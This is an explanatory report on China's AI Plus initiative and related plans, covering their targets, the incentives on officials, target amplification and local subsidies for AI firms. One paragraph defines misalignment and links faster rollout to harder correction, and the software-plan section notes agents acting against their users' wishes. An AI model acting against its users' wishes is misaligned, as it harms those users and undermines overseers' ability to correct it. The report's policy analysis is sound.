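# China's AI catch-up goals and the AI Plus initiative: do they push developers to move faster?

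## What do China's catch-up goals and the AI Plus initiative ask for?

The AI Plus initiative is the Chinese government's campaign to put artificial intelligence to use across the economy, public services and government itself. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its terms in August 2025, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The initiative builds on two older aims. Since 2017 the government has wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has also pressed for self-reliance, which means making key technologies, above all chips and software, without depending on foreign suppliers. Together, the goals range from chip design to elder care. Whether they make Chinese developers move faster is harder to say, partly because they call for both building stronger AI models and spreading the use of existing ones, which can happen at different speeds.

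### Who sets the goals

The State Council gives general orders, and agencies below it fill in the detail. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees factories, telecoms and software, and has written several of the sector plans. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which AI services may reach the public. A developer must first pass security checks and register the service with the CAC, a procedure called filing. Provinces and cities write their own AI plans and have their own budgets and investment funds.

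The State Council announced AI Plus in a type of document called "opinions", which ministries and local governments have to act on even though the name suggests advice. It is not a law passed by the legislature, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) does not mention any sum of money. It is addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, which are to adapt it to local conditions. It mentions companies only as parties for officials to encourage, support or "incubate". Any push on developers therefore has to come through another body, such as a ministry with a plan to carry out or a city with money to spend.

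### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The goal of catching up and then leading goes back to the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). China's AI was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, some of its technologies and applications were to lead the world by 2025, and the country was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan's numerical targets were for the size of the industry rather than for what models could do. The core AI industry was to pass 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and the wider group of related industries was to pass 10 trillion by 2030. The authorities still expect 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) for 2030, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

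China's 2017 AI plan acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips. It also called for the first ethical norms by 2020, and for initial AI laws and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025.

Chips then became China's most serious gap, as the US government and its partners restricted the country's access to advanced semiconductors from 2022 to 2025. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo, a China analyst at the Asia Society, points out that officials drafted the previous five-year plan before most of these restrictions and before generative AI took off. He finds that the new plan puts far more emphasis on security of supply, and that its focus on self-reliance is unprecedented.

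China's legislature passed that plan, the 15th, in March 2026, and it runs to 2030. One part of it deals with self-reliance. In the English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software, machine tools and a few other fields. Their frontier projects include high-performance AI chips with the software to run on them, and research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Government buyers are to purchase more domestically developed products.

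The plan's chapters on AI come after that. The planners want national clusters of data centres to provide compute, the processing power used to train and run models. They also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" ones, and a hardware and software ecosystem under China's own control. For models, they want better architectures, cheaper training, and progress on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software or devices. Half a sentence concerns "exploring pathways towards general AI". A chapter on AI Plus lists the same fields as the 2025 opinions but omits their percentages. In the next chapter, on regulation, the planners promise stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and a risk management system covering an AI product's whole life.

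Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Word counts are weak evidence of effort, and Triolo adds that China's five-year plans have long been high-level guidance. Still, the mood seems to have changed. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up with the United States. "Catch-up" now describes China's goals for chips and basic software, where the planners write of weak links, better than its goals for using AI, where they want to "seize strategic advantages".

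### What the August 2025 opinions contain

The slogan AI Plus is a little older than the opinions, which added dates and percentages. Xinhua notes that the slogan has appeared in the government's annual work report for three years running, so it first appeared there in 2024.

The State Council names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Scientists are to get specialised models and shared datasets. Factories are to use AI from design through to operation, and farmers are to get smart machinery and AI-assisted breeding. Consumers are to get AI phones, robots and companionship apps. The plans for livelihoods include virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, and agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Uses in governance range from public tendering to disaster warning and policing. Global cooperation covers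 diplomacy, chiefly open-source technology and help for poorer countries. The usual verb is "accelerate", but there are exceptions, such as AI in government offices, which is to advance "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion".

The "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035, that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", has no numerical target.

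A penetration rate is a share of some group, and the State Council does not define the group. It could be people, households, firms, or devices sold in a given year. If the group is new phones, manufacturers could pass 70% by shipping every handset with an assistant installed, whether or not anyone opens it. If the group is firms that hand real work to an agent, reaching 70% in little more than two years would be a drastic change. Combining devices and agents in one figure also makes the target easier to meet, since a smartwatch and a program that books freight would both count. The wording had also softened by December 2026. In Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026), adoption "could pass 90 percent" by 2030, which reads more like a forecast than an order, and "related applications" have been added to the list of things to count.

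The second half of the opinions covers how to reach the goals. The State Council supports work on basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient training, plus a system for assessing what models can do. It also wants "breakthrough innovation" in chips, software to go with them, and very large computing clusters. These two passages are the most directly relevant to how strong Chinese models become, and neither contains a target or a date.

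Other passages concern risk-taking. The State Council tells officials to refine "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" systems for AI applications, which in Chinese administrative language usually means not blaming people when an honest experiment fails. It does not say who would grant this tolerance or whether it would cover experiments that harm the public. It also wants government funding and procurement to support AI, along with long-term capital and ways for investors to share their risks. In the same passage, it tells regulators to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean stricter checks, faster ones, or both.

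The State Council's opinions cover the risks of AI itself in one paragraph, the last before the closing instructions. The State Council asks officials to prevent harm from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Supervision is to be "inclusive and prudent", with rules graded by category. The paragraph sets no deadline and names no responsible agency, and the opinions don't make any rollout target conditional on a safety result. China regulates AI mainly through other instruments, including the filing rules and, since May 2026, rules on agents, so the paragraph's brevity proves less than it may seem to. But the opinions give officials a percentage target for AI use by 2027 and no such target for safety.

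### How ministries turned the goals into sector plans

The ministries then had to turn these goals into workable plans, and the manufacturing plan of January 2026 is the clearest example. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which seven other bodies co-signed, replaces the percentages with counts. By 2027, three to five general-purpose models are to be in deep use in manufacturing. Industry is to have 1,000 "high-level" agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical "application scenarios", the Chinese policy term for a particular use in a particular setting. MIIT will also select 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy.

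Counts like these are easier to check than a penetration rate with no stated denominator, but they are also easier to meet. The targets don't define what makes an agent high-level, and the ministry can reach its target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises simply by selecting that many. The plan also seeks stronger technology, with support for "high-end training chips" and a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027, but it sets no numerical targets for either.

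MIIT set similar targets for the sectors closest to it. In telecoms, it wants more than 30 high-value use cases by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026). Its software plan followed in September 2026. Xinhua reports that the plan calls for AI coding tools to reach more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028, and for the industry to build 100 agent-based benchmark applications and at least five high-quality open-source projects by then.

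The software plan is more definite about security than the 2025 opinions. In *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发*, a report for Science and Technology Daily, Cui Shuang (崔爽, 2026) cites Wang Weiwei, a deputy director at MIIT, as saying that officials would roll out the security requirements together with the rest of the plan. Software products are to be controllable and leave a trace of everything they do. This addresses the problem of agents acting against their users' wishes more directly than the State Council's list of hallucinations and bias does. But it is still only a principle, while the plan sets numerical targets for rollout.

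In June 2026, the commerce ministry led eight departments in issuing a plan for consumption. *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People*, a Geopolitechs commentary on the plan, calls it the demand side of AI Plus. Households could get subsidies for trading in old products for AI-enabled ones, and interest subsidies on consumer loans, while a national AI investment fund would put capital into the industry. The commentary compares these tools to those China used earlier for electric vehicles. Security and risk management take up a fairly small part of the text.

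The latest plan sets almost no numerical targets. In opinions released on 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (住房城乡建设部, 2026) and eight other bodies call for "a batch of" flagship projects, "a batch of" agents for running cities and "a batch of" new uses in public services by 2030. The agents and the models behind them must be under China's own control, so the rollout plan also includes the self-reliance goal. Cities are to spend within their means, and officials are to be strict about approving smart-city projects. But the results of high-value uses are to count in "relevant evaluation systems", which gives local officials a reason to produce such results.

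| Sector plan | Made public | Lead ministry | Goals | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | January 2026 | MIIT | 3–5 general-purpose models in deep use; 1,000 agents; 100 datasets; 500 scenarios; 1,000 benchmark firms | 2027 | MIIT |
| Consumption | June 2026 | Commerce | Trade-in and loan subsidies, investment fund; the commentary cites no counts | – | Geopolitechs |
| Telecoms | June 2026 | MIIT | More than 30 high-value use cases | 2028 | Xinhua |
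| Software | September 2026 | MIIT | Coding tools in 20,000 firms; 100 agent applications; 100 upgrade projects; at least 5 open-source projects | 2028 | Xinhua, Cui |
| Urban governance | December 2026 | Housing | "A batch of" projects, agents and new uses | 2030 | Housing ministry |

### Two kinds of speed

Nearly every number in these plans concerns rollout, the spread of existing models into products, firms and public bodies. Examples of rollout include a hospital putting a chatbot on its booking line and a factory using a model to inspect welds. Rollout is different from capability gains, which are improvements in what the strongest models can do and come from research and from training runs on large amounts of compute. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* likewise reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

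Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, said in November 2026 that the main obstacles to large-scale AI use in manufacturing are strict demands on data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large models (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). If he is right, a much stronger model would do little by itself to help meet the factory targets, and a ministry could meet them with the models it has.

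They also support each other. Products in daily use bring in revenue and show developers how people use AI, and Geopolitechs notes that the consumption plan expressly counts on this to improve the technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the five-year plan likewise calls for valuable uses to drive the "iterative upgrading" of models. But the two also compete for chips, since a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. The plans alone do not show which effect is larger in China.

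A policy speeds up capability gains if developers reach a given level of capability sooner than they would have without it. It speeds up rollout if a given share of firms or people start using AI sooner. It slows either one if that point comes later. A policy can also speed up one thing and slow another. For example, an order to use domestic chips might help a chip industry grow faster but delay the next model.

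The hard part of applying this definition is judging what would have happened without the policy. Growth after a policy doesn't prove that the policy caused it, because companies have their own motives. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, observed that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets in 2017. Companies also act on what they expect. Charles Sun of Yale points out in the DigiChina forum that the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the 15th Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had in practice come to require it. Comparing the months before and after a document's release would miss this kind of effect.

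The pace of capability gains and the pace of rollout both matter for misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. If capabilities improve faster, researchers have less time to learn how to detect and correct such goals before a stronger model arrives. Faster rollout also means that models with undiscovered faults can act in more places, where they may be hard to withdraw.

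## How does a target set in Beijing become pressure on officials and companies?

The State Council's AI Plus opinions give officials instructions, but they place no duty on companies and have no budget. Companies and investors still moved fast after earlier documents of this kind. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and followed the earlier campaigns closely, explains this as "call-and-response" in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025). In his account, the leadership calls by announcing that a technology matters to it, and officials, universities, companies and investors respond with their own projects, most of which nobody in Beijing has specified.

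### From signal to money

The call sets grand goals and gives a very long list of things to "promote" and "encourage". Sheehan compares it to an American executive order, but vaguer and with a far wider audience that includes even parents deciding what their children should study. He doesn't take the 70% and 90% targets literally and thinks they are close to impossible to meet. The targets matter because officials read them as a sign of what their superiors will reward.

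Ministries and local governments then write their own plans, and individual officials look for projects they can show. Sheehan says these officials can expect better performance marks and faster promotion if they do "something, anything" to advance the technology. Their projects create subsidies, contracts and pilot sites. Private companies and investors see the money, expect more of it, and rush in. This last step is the one that reaches AI developers, and Sheehan considers it the most important. The best Chinese start-ups have usually tried to avoid government paperwork, so in his view private capital did more than the subsidies.

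He collected examples in 2018, the year after the national AI plan. Transport officials in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, could work with the technology company Baidu on self-driving cars. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. In Nanjing, a development zone put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there.

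The central government didn't have to order any of these projects. Sheehan admits that many were individually wasteful, but argues that they can pay off in aggregate if the technology is useful enough in enough places. He believes the 2017 plan and its predecessor, the 2015 Internet Plus campaign, had a real effect, based on what he saw and on conversations with founders, investors and students. He also says that a campaign's effect can't be fully separated from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes take credit for what was happening anyway.

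The investment figures from that time have the same problem. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reports that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But the plan came out in July 2017, halfway through the year, and Singer points out that China already had a fast-growing venture industry which the government could redirect.

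Provinces have responded to AI Plus with many written plans. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the new five-year plans of China's 31 provinces. Eighteen provinces have made arrangements for all six of the State Council's fields. Twenty-seven plan datasets, 23 plan computing infrastructure, and 17 are focusing on models and algorithms, so AI Plus has produced some local support for building AI as well as using it. Only nine are backing general-purpose large models. An NDRC official quoted in the same article warns the provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion", which suggests that planners worry some places are responding too strongly.

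### Why officials respond: the promotion tournament

Sheehan's account depends on officials expecting a reward. The best-known theory of that reward is the promotion tournament, in which local leaders at the same level compete for a few higher posts and the party promotes those who do best on the goals it has set. In most of the research, that goal is economic growth, so a provincial leader has reason to build an industrial park without being ordered to, because he could lose a promotion to a rival whose province grows faster.

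In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. They found that leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. This was the founding evidence for what became one of the most cited ideas in the study of Chinese politics.

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that officials win promotion by delivering economic growth. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, list ten studies, including the original. Three found that growth or revenue significantly improved an official's chances of promotion, five found no significant effect, and two found an effect in counties but not in prefectures or provinces. (A prefecture is the level between a county and a province, usually a large city with the counties around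 it.) Michael Wiebe's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no evidence that growth helped prefecture leaders win promotion. Wiebe, whose work is among the ten, also retested the prefecture studies in the most prominent journals that had found such an effect. He concluded that their results do not hold up under reasonable changes in method, as quoted in the blog discussion *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021).

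*Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) examined provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that economic growth did not improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did.

Pang and colleagues think most of this research addresses the wrong question, because even if the party does promote high performers, an ambitious official may prefer to cultivate a patron or pay a bribe. So they tested officials' behaviour directly, using prefectures' budget spending and their financing companies' borrowing between 2000 and 2015. If the theory were right, leaders' effort should have varied with the number of open posts and their own chances of promotion. They found no significant difference.

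Promotion for local leaders appears to depend on following central policy as well as on growth. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through about 3.7 million documents. They gave each prefecture leader an innovation score for starting new policies and a compliance score for adopting central policies early. Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2% more likely to be promoted, while the compliance score made no difference. After 2013, the innovation effect disappeared, and a leader whose compliance score was one standard deviation higher was 7.8% more likely to be promoted. The pattern holds when they control for local growth.

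Before 2013, a typical new central policy reached about ten prefectures within three years. After that, it reached nearly thirty. Local documents also began to follow the wording of the central originals much more closely. Researchers attribute these changes to Xi Jinping's effort, from late 2012, to make local officials carry out central orders.

These findings are correlations, and the policy data end in 2020, before AI Plus. Still, they fit AI Plus better than the older theory does. AI Plus is a central policy issued by the State Council, and an official can adopt it early at little political risk. Luo and colleagues found that local leaders tend to avoid copying policies from close rivals, since that would help the rival's career, but that this concern disappears when the policy comes from Beijing.

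Officials can adopt a policy early even when it is of little use locally. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a study summary from SCCEI, Stanford's research centre on the Chinese economy, reports that industrial policies from the centre fit local conditions an estimated 18–22% worse than those developed locally. Central directives put wind farms in provinces with little wind, for example. The summary puts the resulting loss of industrial output at about 400 billion yuan a year. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu, also dates the turn to central control to 2013, and names industry-wide overcapacity as a possible result of such policies. An official who earns credit for adopting AI Plus quickly has less reason to ask whether the local hospital or steelworks needs it.

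### Target amplification

Local governments can raise a central target, and the level below them can raise it again. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls this "top-down amplification" and studies it in economic growth targets, which governments at every level in China announce each year although no law obliges anyone to meet them. Its co-author Li-An Zhou had also co-written the founding paper on the promotion tournament. The growth targets below are from the article's 2017 draft, and the averages for the lower levels exclude the four cities run directly by the central government.

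| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average prefecture target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| 2008 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

In 2012 the average prefecture was aiming for almost six points more growth than the central government had asked for.

The authors explain this with a model of a contest in which k officials under the same superior compete for one promotion, worth V to each of them. Each official chooses an effort x, which costs him ½cx², and more effort produces more growth. His score depends on his growth, and his chance of promotion is his score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. The superior chooses the target. Missing it carries no penalty, but the authors assume that a higher target raises e, the percentage by which a score rises when growth rises by 1%. Officials then work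 harder because the same increase in growth raises their scores by more.

The superior can't raise the target without limit, because an official who finds the contest too demanding can stop trying. If all k officials are alike, each wins with a chance of 1/k, so the contest is worth entering only while V/k is at least as large as the cost ½cx². The superior's best choice is to raise the target until the two are equal, which means cx² = 2V/k. The officials, for their part, choose the effort that suits them best, and in the model this satisfies (k − 1)Ve = k²cx². Putting the first equation into the second gives:

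e = 2k / (k − 1)

Only the number of competitors now affects e, because the value of the promotion and the burden of effort have cancelled out. China has 31 provinces, so e for the contest among their leaders is 62/30, or about 2.07. For a province with ten prefectures, e is 20/9, or about 2.22. A higher e requires a higher target, so the province sets its prefectures a higher target than the central government sets the provinces. With fewer rivals, each official has a better chance of winning and will tolerate more pressure before giving up. The average prefecture has only eight or nine counties, so it should set them a higher target still.

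The model predicts that provinces with more cities will set lower targets, and they do. Each additional major city was associated with a five-year growth target about 0.13 percentage points lower. The evidence did not support two rival explanations. If local leaders set high targets to get more money from higher levels of government, high targets should be associated with larger transfers, but they were not. If leaders used high targets to show loyalty, announcing one should have helped their careers, but there was no sign that it did.

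I would not lean too heavily on the model, because it assumes that growth helps an official get promoted, which most later studies failed to confirm. In the paper's own estimates, based on prefecture leaders from 2003 to 2014, growth had a significant effect only after adjusting for each official's age, tenure and education. The finding on loyalty may also be out of date, because the period it covers ends just when, according to Luo and colleagues, compliance began to benefit officials. The pattern in the table does not depend on the model or the loyalty finding.

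The last row of the table matters most for AI Plus because it shows that officials amplify a target as long as they think their superiors care about it. In May 2014 Xi announced a "new normal" of slower growth, and the party began to give growth less weight in judging local leaders. Amplification shrank almost at once. In 2015 some provinces even set growth targets below the central one, which had not happened since at least 1997.

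A hypothetical example shows how amplification could raise the AI Plus target of 70% by 2027. Suppose a province adds five points to the target, a city adds five more, and a county adds another five, so the county aims for 85%. Suppose also that at the start of 2026, 40% of whatever group the officials are counting already uses AI. Meeting the national target would then require a rise of 15 points a year for two years, while the county would need 22.5 points a year, or 50% more. The county could leave only 15% of the group without AI, compared with 30% under the national target, and the last to adopt it are likely to be those for whom AI is least useful or most difficult. The added points also protect higher-level officials, because the county could miss its own target by ten points and still exceed the national one.

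The record so far is mixed. Chongqing's city government (2025), in its AI Plus action plan, aims for a penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027. Chongqing ranks as a province, so the first level of government below Beijing both raised the target and brought it forward. Fujian adopted the national targets of 70% and 90% with their original dates, according to gmt8press' *Fujian* (2025), a news flash. This is what one would expect from officials who gain more by complying than by standing out.

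Some provinces have set revenue targets, which are easier to measure than a penetration rate. China Electronics News (2026) reports that Zhejiang wants its larger makers of AI devices to reach more than 500 billion yuan in revenue by 2027, and that Shandong wants about 400 billion yuan from the same industry in 2026. These targets also put more direct pressure on companies, because a provincial official who needs to meet them has a reason to call the manufacturers. But they cover sales of phones, computers and robots, and a province could meet them without any improvement in the AI models inside.

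A target can also stop working once officials are sure to meet it. In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues studied local governments that had to meet a minimum air quality standard. Once a government was certain to meet its target, the air got significantly worse because officials went back to promoting growth. The AI Plus penetration rates are also minimum targets, so a local government that measures penetration in an easy group could report 70% early and then turn to other priorities.

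### Pressure that needs little new money

Subsidies and venture funds are expensive, but officials have cheaper ways to respond. Sheehan calls one of them "policy as permission". An official who tries out AI in a clinic or tax office risks being blamed if it fails. A State Council document that praises such experiments gives him some political cover, though Sheehan says it only makes officials a little less afraid. The opinions' language about tolerating errors has the same purpose.

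Government permission can help developers in ways that subsidies don't. The State Council encourages universities to count contributions to open-source software towards students' credits. It also wants rules on data and copyright that are "suitable for AI development", and more open access to copyrighted works that public money paid for. Chinese courts have given mixed rulings on the use of copyrighted works as training data, and Sheehan thinks the State Council's opinions could encourage judges to give developers more freedom. He compares this with the $1.5 billion that the American developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case in 2025. If judges do respond this way, data would be cheaper and legally safer to use, making this one of the few parts of the campaign that could help developers train stronger models.

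Targets also reach companies through public procurement. A hospital or police force can spend its existing software budget on an AI product, as the Beijing police bureau did after the 2017 plan. Such a contract gives a young company revenue and a customer to show to others, but it also gives the buyer influence over the product. Zhipu, for example, moved early to Chinese-made chips because its public-sector customers had come to expect them.

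The government can push hardest on the companies it owns. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees the central state-owned enterprises, including the big energy, steel and telecoms groups. In January 2026 its vice-chairman promised a dedicated AI strategy for these firms for 2026–30 (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). Two weeks later its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to "raise their political stance" and spread AI across sectors (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). That is strong language in a state enterprise because it makes adopting AI a matter of loyalty rather than a business decision.

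At a meeting in December 2025, SASAC counted nearly 1,000 AI application scenarios at state firms in 16 industries, according to Liu's *2026年,中央企业将更好催生新质生产力*. By November 2026 it had picked around 100 as benchmarks for other firms, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. In one of them, the steelmaker Baowu uses AI to control a furnace from loading to tapping, which earns it tens of millions of yuan a year, a tiny gain for a company of its size. State firms also supply AI. They have built more than 100 models for particular industries, some of them on their own foundation models, and telecoms operators are building computing clusters.

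It is unclear whether AI goals count in the performance reviews of these firms' managers. No published rule appears to require it. SASAC's planning chief described the campaign's progress in some detail in November 2026, but Science and Technology Daily's account of his briefing does not mention reviews. The closest thing to such a rule is a clause in the State Council's August 2025 opinions that calls for better assessment and risk supervision of state capital invested in AI. That clause concerns how to judge investments, and it could make managers bolder if SASAC forgives honest losses, or more cautious if it does not.

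China has formal rules for assessing every province's leaders on carbon emissions, but no known equivalent for AI Plus. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the carbon rules in April 2026. The rules list the indicators, which include total emissions and coal use, and put the party's personnel department in charge of guiding the assessment. For AI, the housing ministry has taken a step in this direction by promising to count high-value AI uses in "relevant evaluation systems", but it did not say which systems it meant. Superiors can still reward AI projects without a published formula. But an official who has to choose between a carbon target and an AI target has more reason to meet the carbon target, because it is formally assessed.

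### Does the campaign method still work?

Sheehan doubts that call-and-response will work as well for AI Plus as it did for Internet Plus. Call-and-response depended on plenty of money and on investors who trusted the government's lead, and he thinks China now lacks both.

Local governments lost much of their income when the housing boom ended, because they had relied partly on selling land to developers. Sheehan cites estimates by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that fiscal revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Some local governments have stopped paying contractors or invented fines to raise cash. They can still announce AI projects, but without money to subsidise or buy anything, Sheehan writes, "you're left with a lot of exhortations but no new incentives".

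Private investment had fallen too. In the data Sheehan uses, investors made 974 deals with Chinese AI companies in 2021, worth about $25 billion, and 510 in 2024, worth $8.6 billion. By early September 2025 the number of deals had almost reached the previous year's total, but they were worth only $5.7 billion, compared with around $100 billion for AI companies in the rest of the world. Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50% in early 2025, and puts the second quarter at $4.7 billion. That one quarter would make up most of Sheehan's total for eight months, so the two are probably counting different things, but both describe a market far below its peak.

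Part of the reason was distrust. From 2020 to 2022 the government cracked down on China's largest technology companies, and in 2023 the CAC blocked the wide release of large language models for about eight months. Officials have courted private companies since then, but Sheehan believes that investors who lost money are reluctant to back the next technology the government promotes.

AI is also harder to spread. Under Internet Plus, a restaurant could join an existing delivery app and take payments by phone within days. A hospital that wants to use a language model has to adapt it to its records, its procedures and the law, which Singer says can take months or years. That work needs either skilled staff or specialised start-ups with patient investors. State-owned enterprises are the easiest firms for the party to mobilise, but Sheehan notes that they are not known for technical talent or for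 adopting new technology quickly.

He then gives counterarguments to his own points. The shortage of money is uneven, and the richer places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, are also where most AI companies are. If these places can show that AI pays, private firms elsewhere will copy them without a subsidy. Investors may have been waiting for a clear signal, and AI Plus is the clearest one yet that the state supports the industry. Rising share prices also make it easier for investors to sell their stakes later. Every country finds integration difficult, and China's robot makers are close to an enormous number of factories.

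On balance, Sheehan sides with the doubters. He thinks China could quite possibly spread AI through its economy within five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper and easier technology, or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs. He also wonders whether the technology boom of the 2010s was more a result of China's wider economic boom than a cause of it. If so, Internet Plus provides little evidence that the method would work in a weaker economy.

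The investment figures on both sides of this argument stop in 2025, so they can't show whether the rebound has come. The wider economy shows some signs of recovery. Profits at China's larger industrial firms rose 18.2% in the first four months of 2026 from a year earlier, and more than doubled among makers of computers, communications equipment and other electronics, according to China Information News (2026). Companies with higher profits can pay for AI themselves. But industrial profits are a poor guide to local budgets, which depended heavily on land. If profitable manufacturers now buy AI because they can afford it, this would support Sheehan's view that the economy matters more than the campaign.

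The doubters' case is weakest on state-owned enterprises, which still have money. Liu reports that the central ones invested about 2 trillion yuan in emerging industries in the first eleven months of 2025, some 40% of all their investment. That category covers much more than AI, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending. But even a small part of it would be large compared with the $8.6 billion, roughly 60 billion yuan, that investors put into Chinese AI companies in all of 2024. If this money replaces venture capital, developers will face a different kind of pressure. A venture investor may pay for a risky attempt at a better model, while a steelmaker or a power company mostly wants a reliable product for its own plants. That would favour rollout over capability gains, except where the state firms build models and computing clusters themselves.

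Sheehan expects policies of this type to have most of their effect within about two years of release. For AI Plus, that period ends in August 2027, a few months before the deadline for the 70% target.

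## What do local governments offer when they compete for AI companies?

Many Chinese local governments are short of money, but they compete for AI companies with refunds, cheap offices, public contracts and investment. Much of this competition is between districts, the level of government below a city. A large district such as Shenzhen's Longgang, where Huawei has its headquarters, has its own AI office and budget. Most of what districts offer makes AI cheaper to use. Very little of it is big enough to matter to a company that trains frontier models, those at or near the highest capability in the world.

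### Refunds, rent and first orders

Compute is the largest item in many of these packages. In early 2026, Longgang district drafted revised AI support measures that would refund up to half of what a company spends on compute, to a maximum of 20 million yuan. The earlier version refunded 30%, up to 6 million. Under the draft, companies could also claim half the price of the AI model services they buy and a fifth of what they pay for training data, each up to an annual limit.

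Two of Longgang's payments reward safety checks. A developer would get up to 500,000 yuan for each model that completes the national filing procedure, and makers of AI devices would get an extra 10% for products that pass a safety test. These payments are small, but they show that a district can use subsidies to encourage caution as well as speed.

Companies may get less than these sums, which are upper limits. Under Longgang's payment rules for the earlier scheme, a company had to spend at least 500,000 yuan on compute and use a supplier equipped to serve the district. If claims exceeded the budget, Longgang cut every payment in proportion. Companies could claim only for the previous year's spending, so the refund was of little use to start-ups that lacked the cash to pay for compute upfront.

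This support is also of little use to the largest developers. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a leading Chinese developer, spent $252 million on research and development in 2025. Longgang's maximum compute refund, about $2.9 million, would cover just over 1% of that.

Since late 2025, local governments have been courting very small businesses they call one-person companies, whose founders use AI tools to do work that once took a team. The term can also cover small teams. For example, Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai, accepts firms of up to about ten people in its 2026 measures for "super individuals".

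Many places offer these founders free workspace. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, offers three years of free rent and cheap compute, as Wang (2026) reports in *China's One-Person Economy*. In the Nansha district of Guangzhou, good projects can get up to 36 months rent-free, then pay half rent, and claim back up to half of their spending on compute and models, according to Zheng (2026), in *从单人成军到蔚然成林，广州南沙以硬核装备助力OPC创业*. Qianhai, a business zone in Shenzhen, promises free shared compute, subsidised flats and, less commonly, access to the international internet, much of which China's censors block, according to the Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*. Other places commit to very little. Bao'an District government (2026), also in Shenzhen, promises "certain support" for AI projects after a review and gives no sums.

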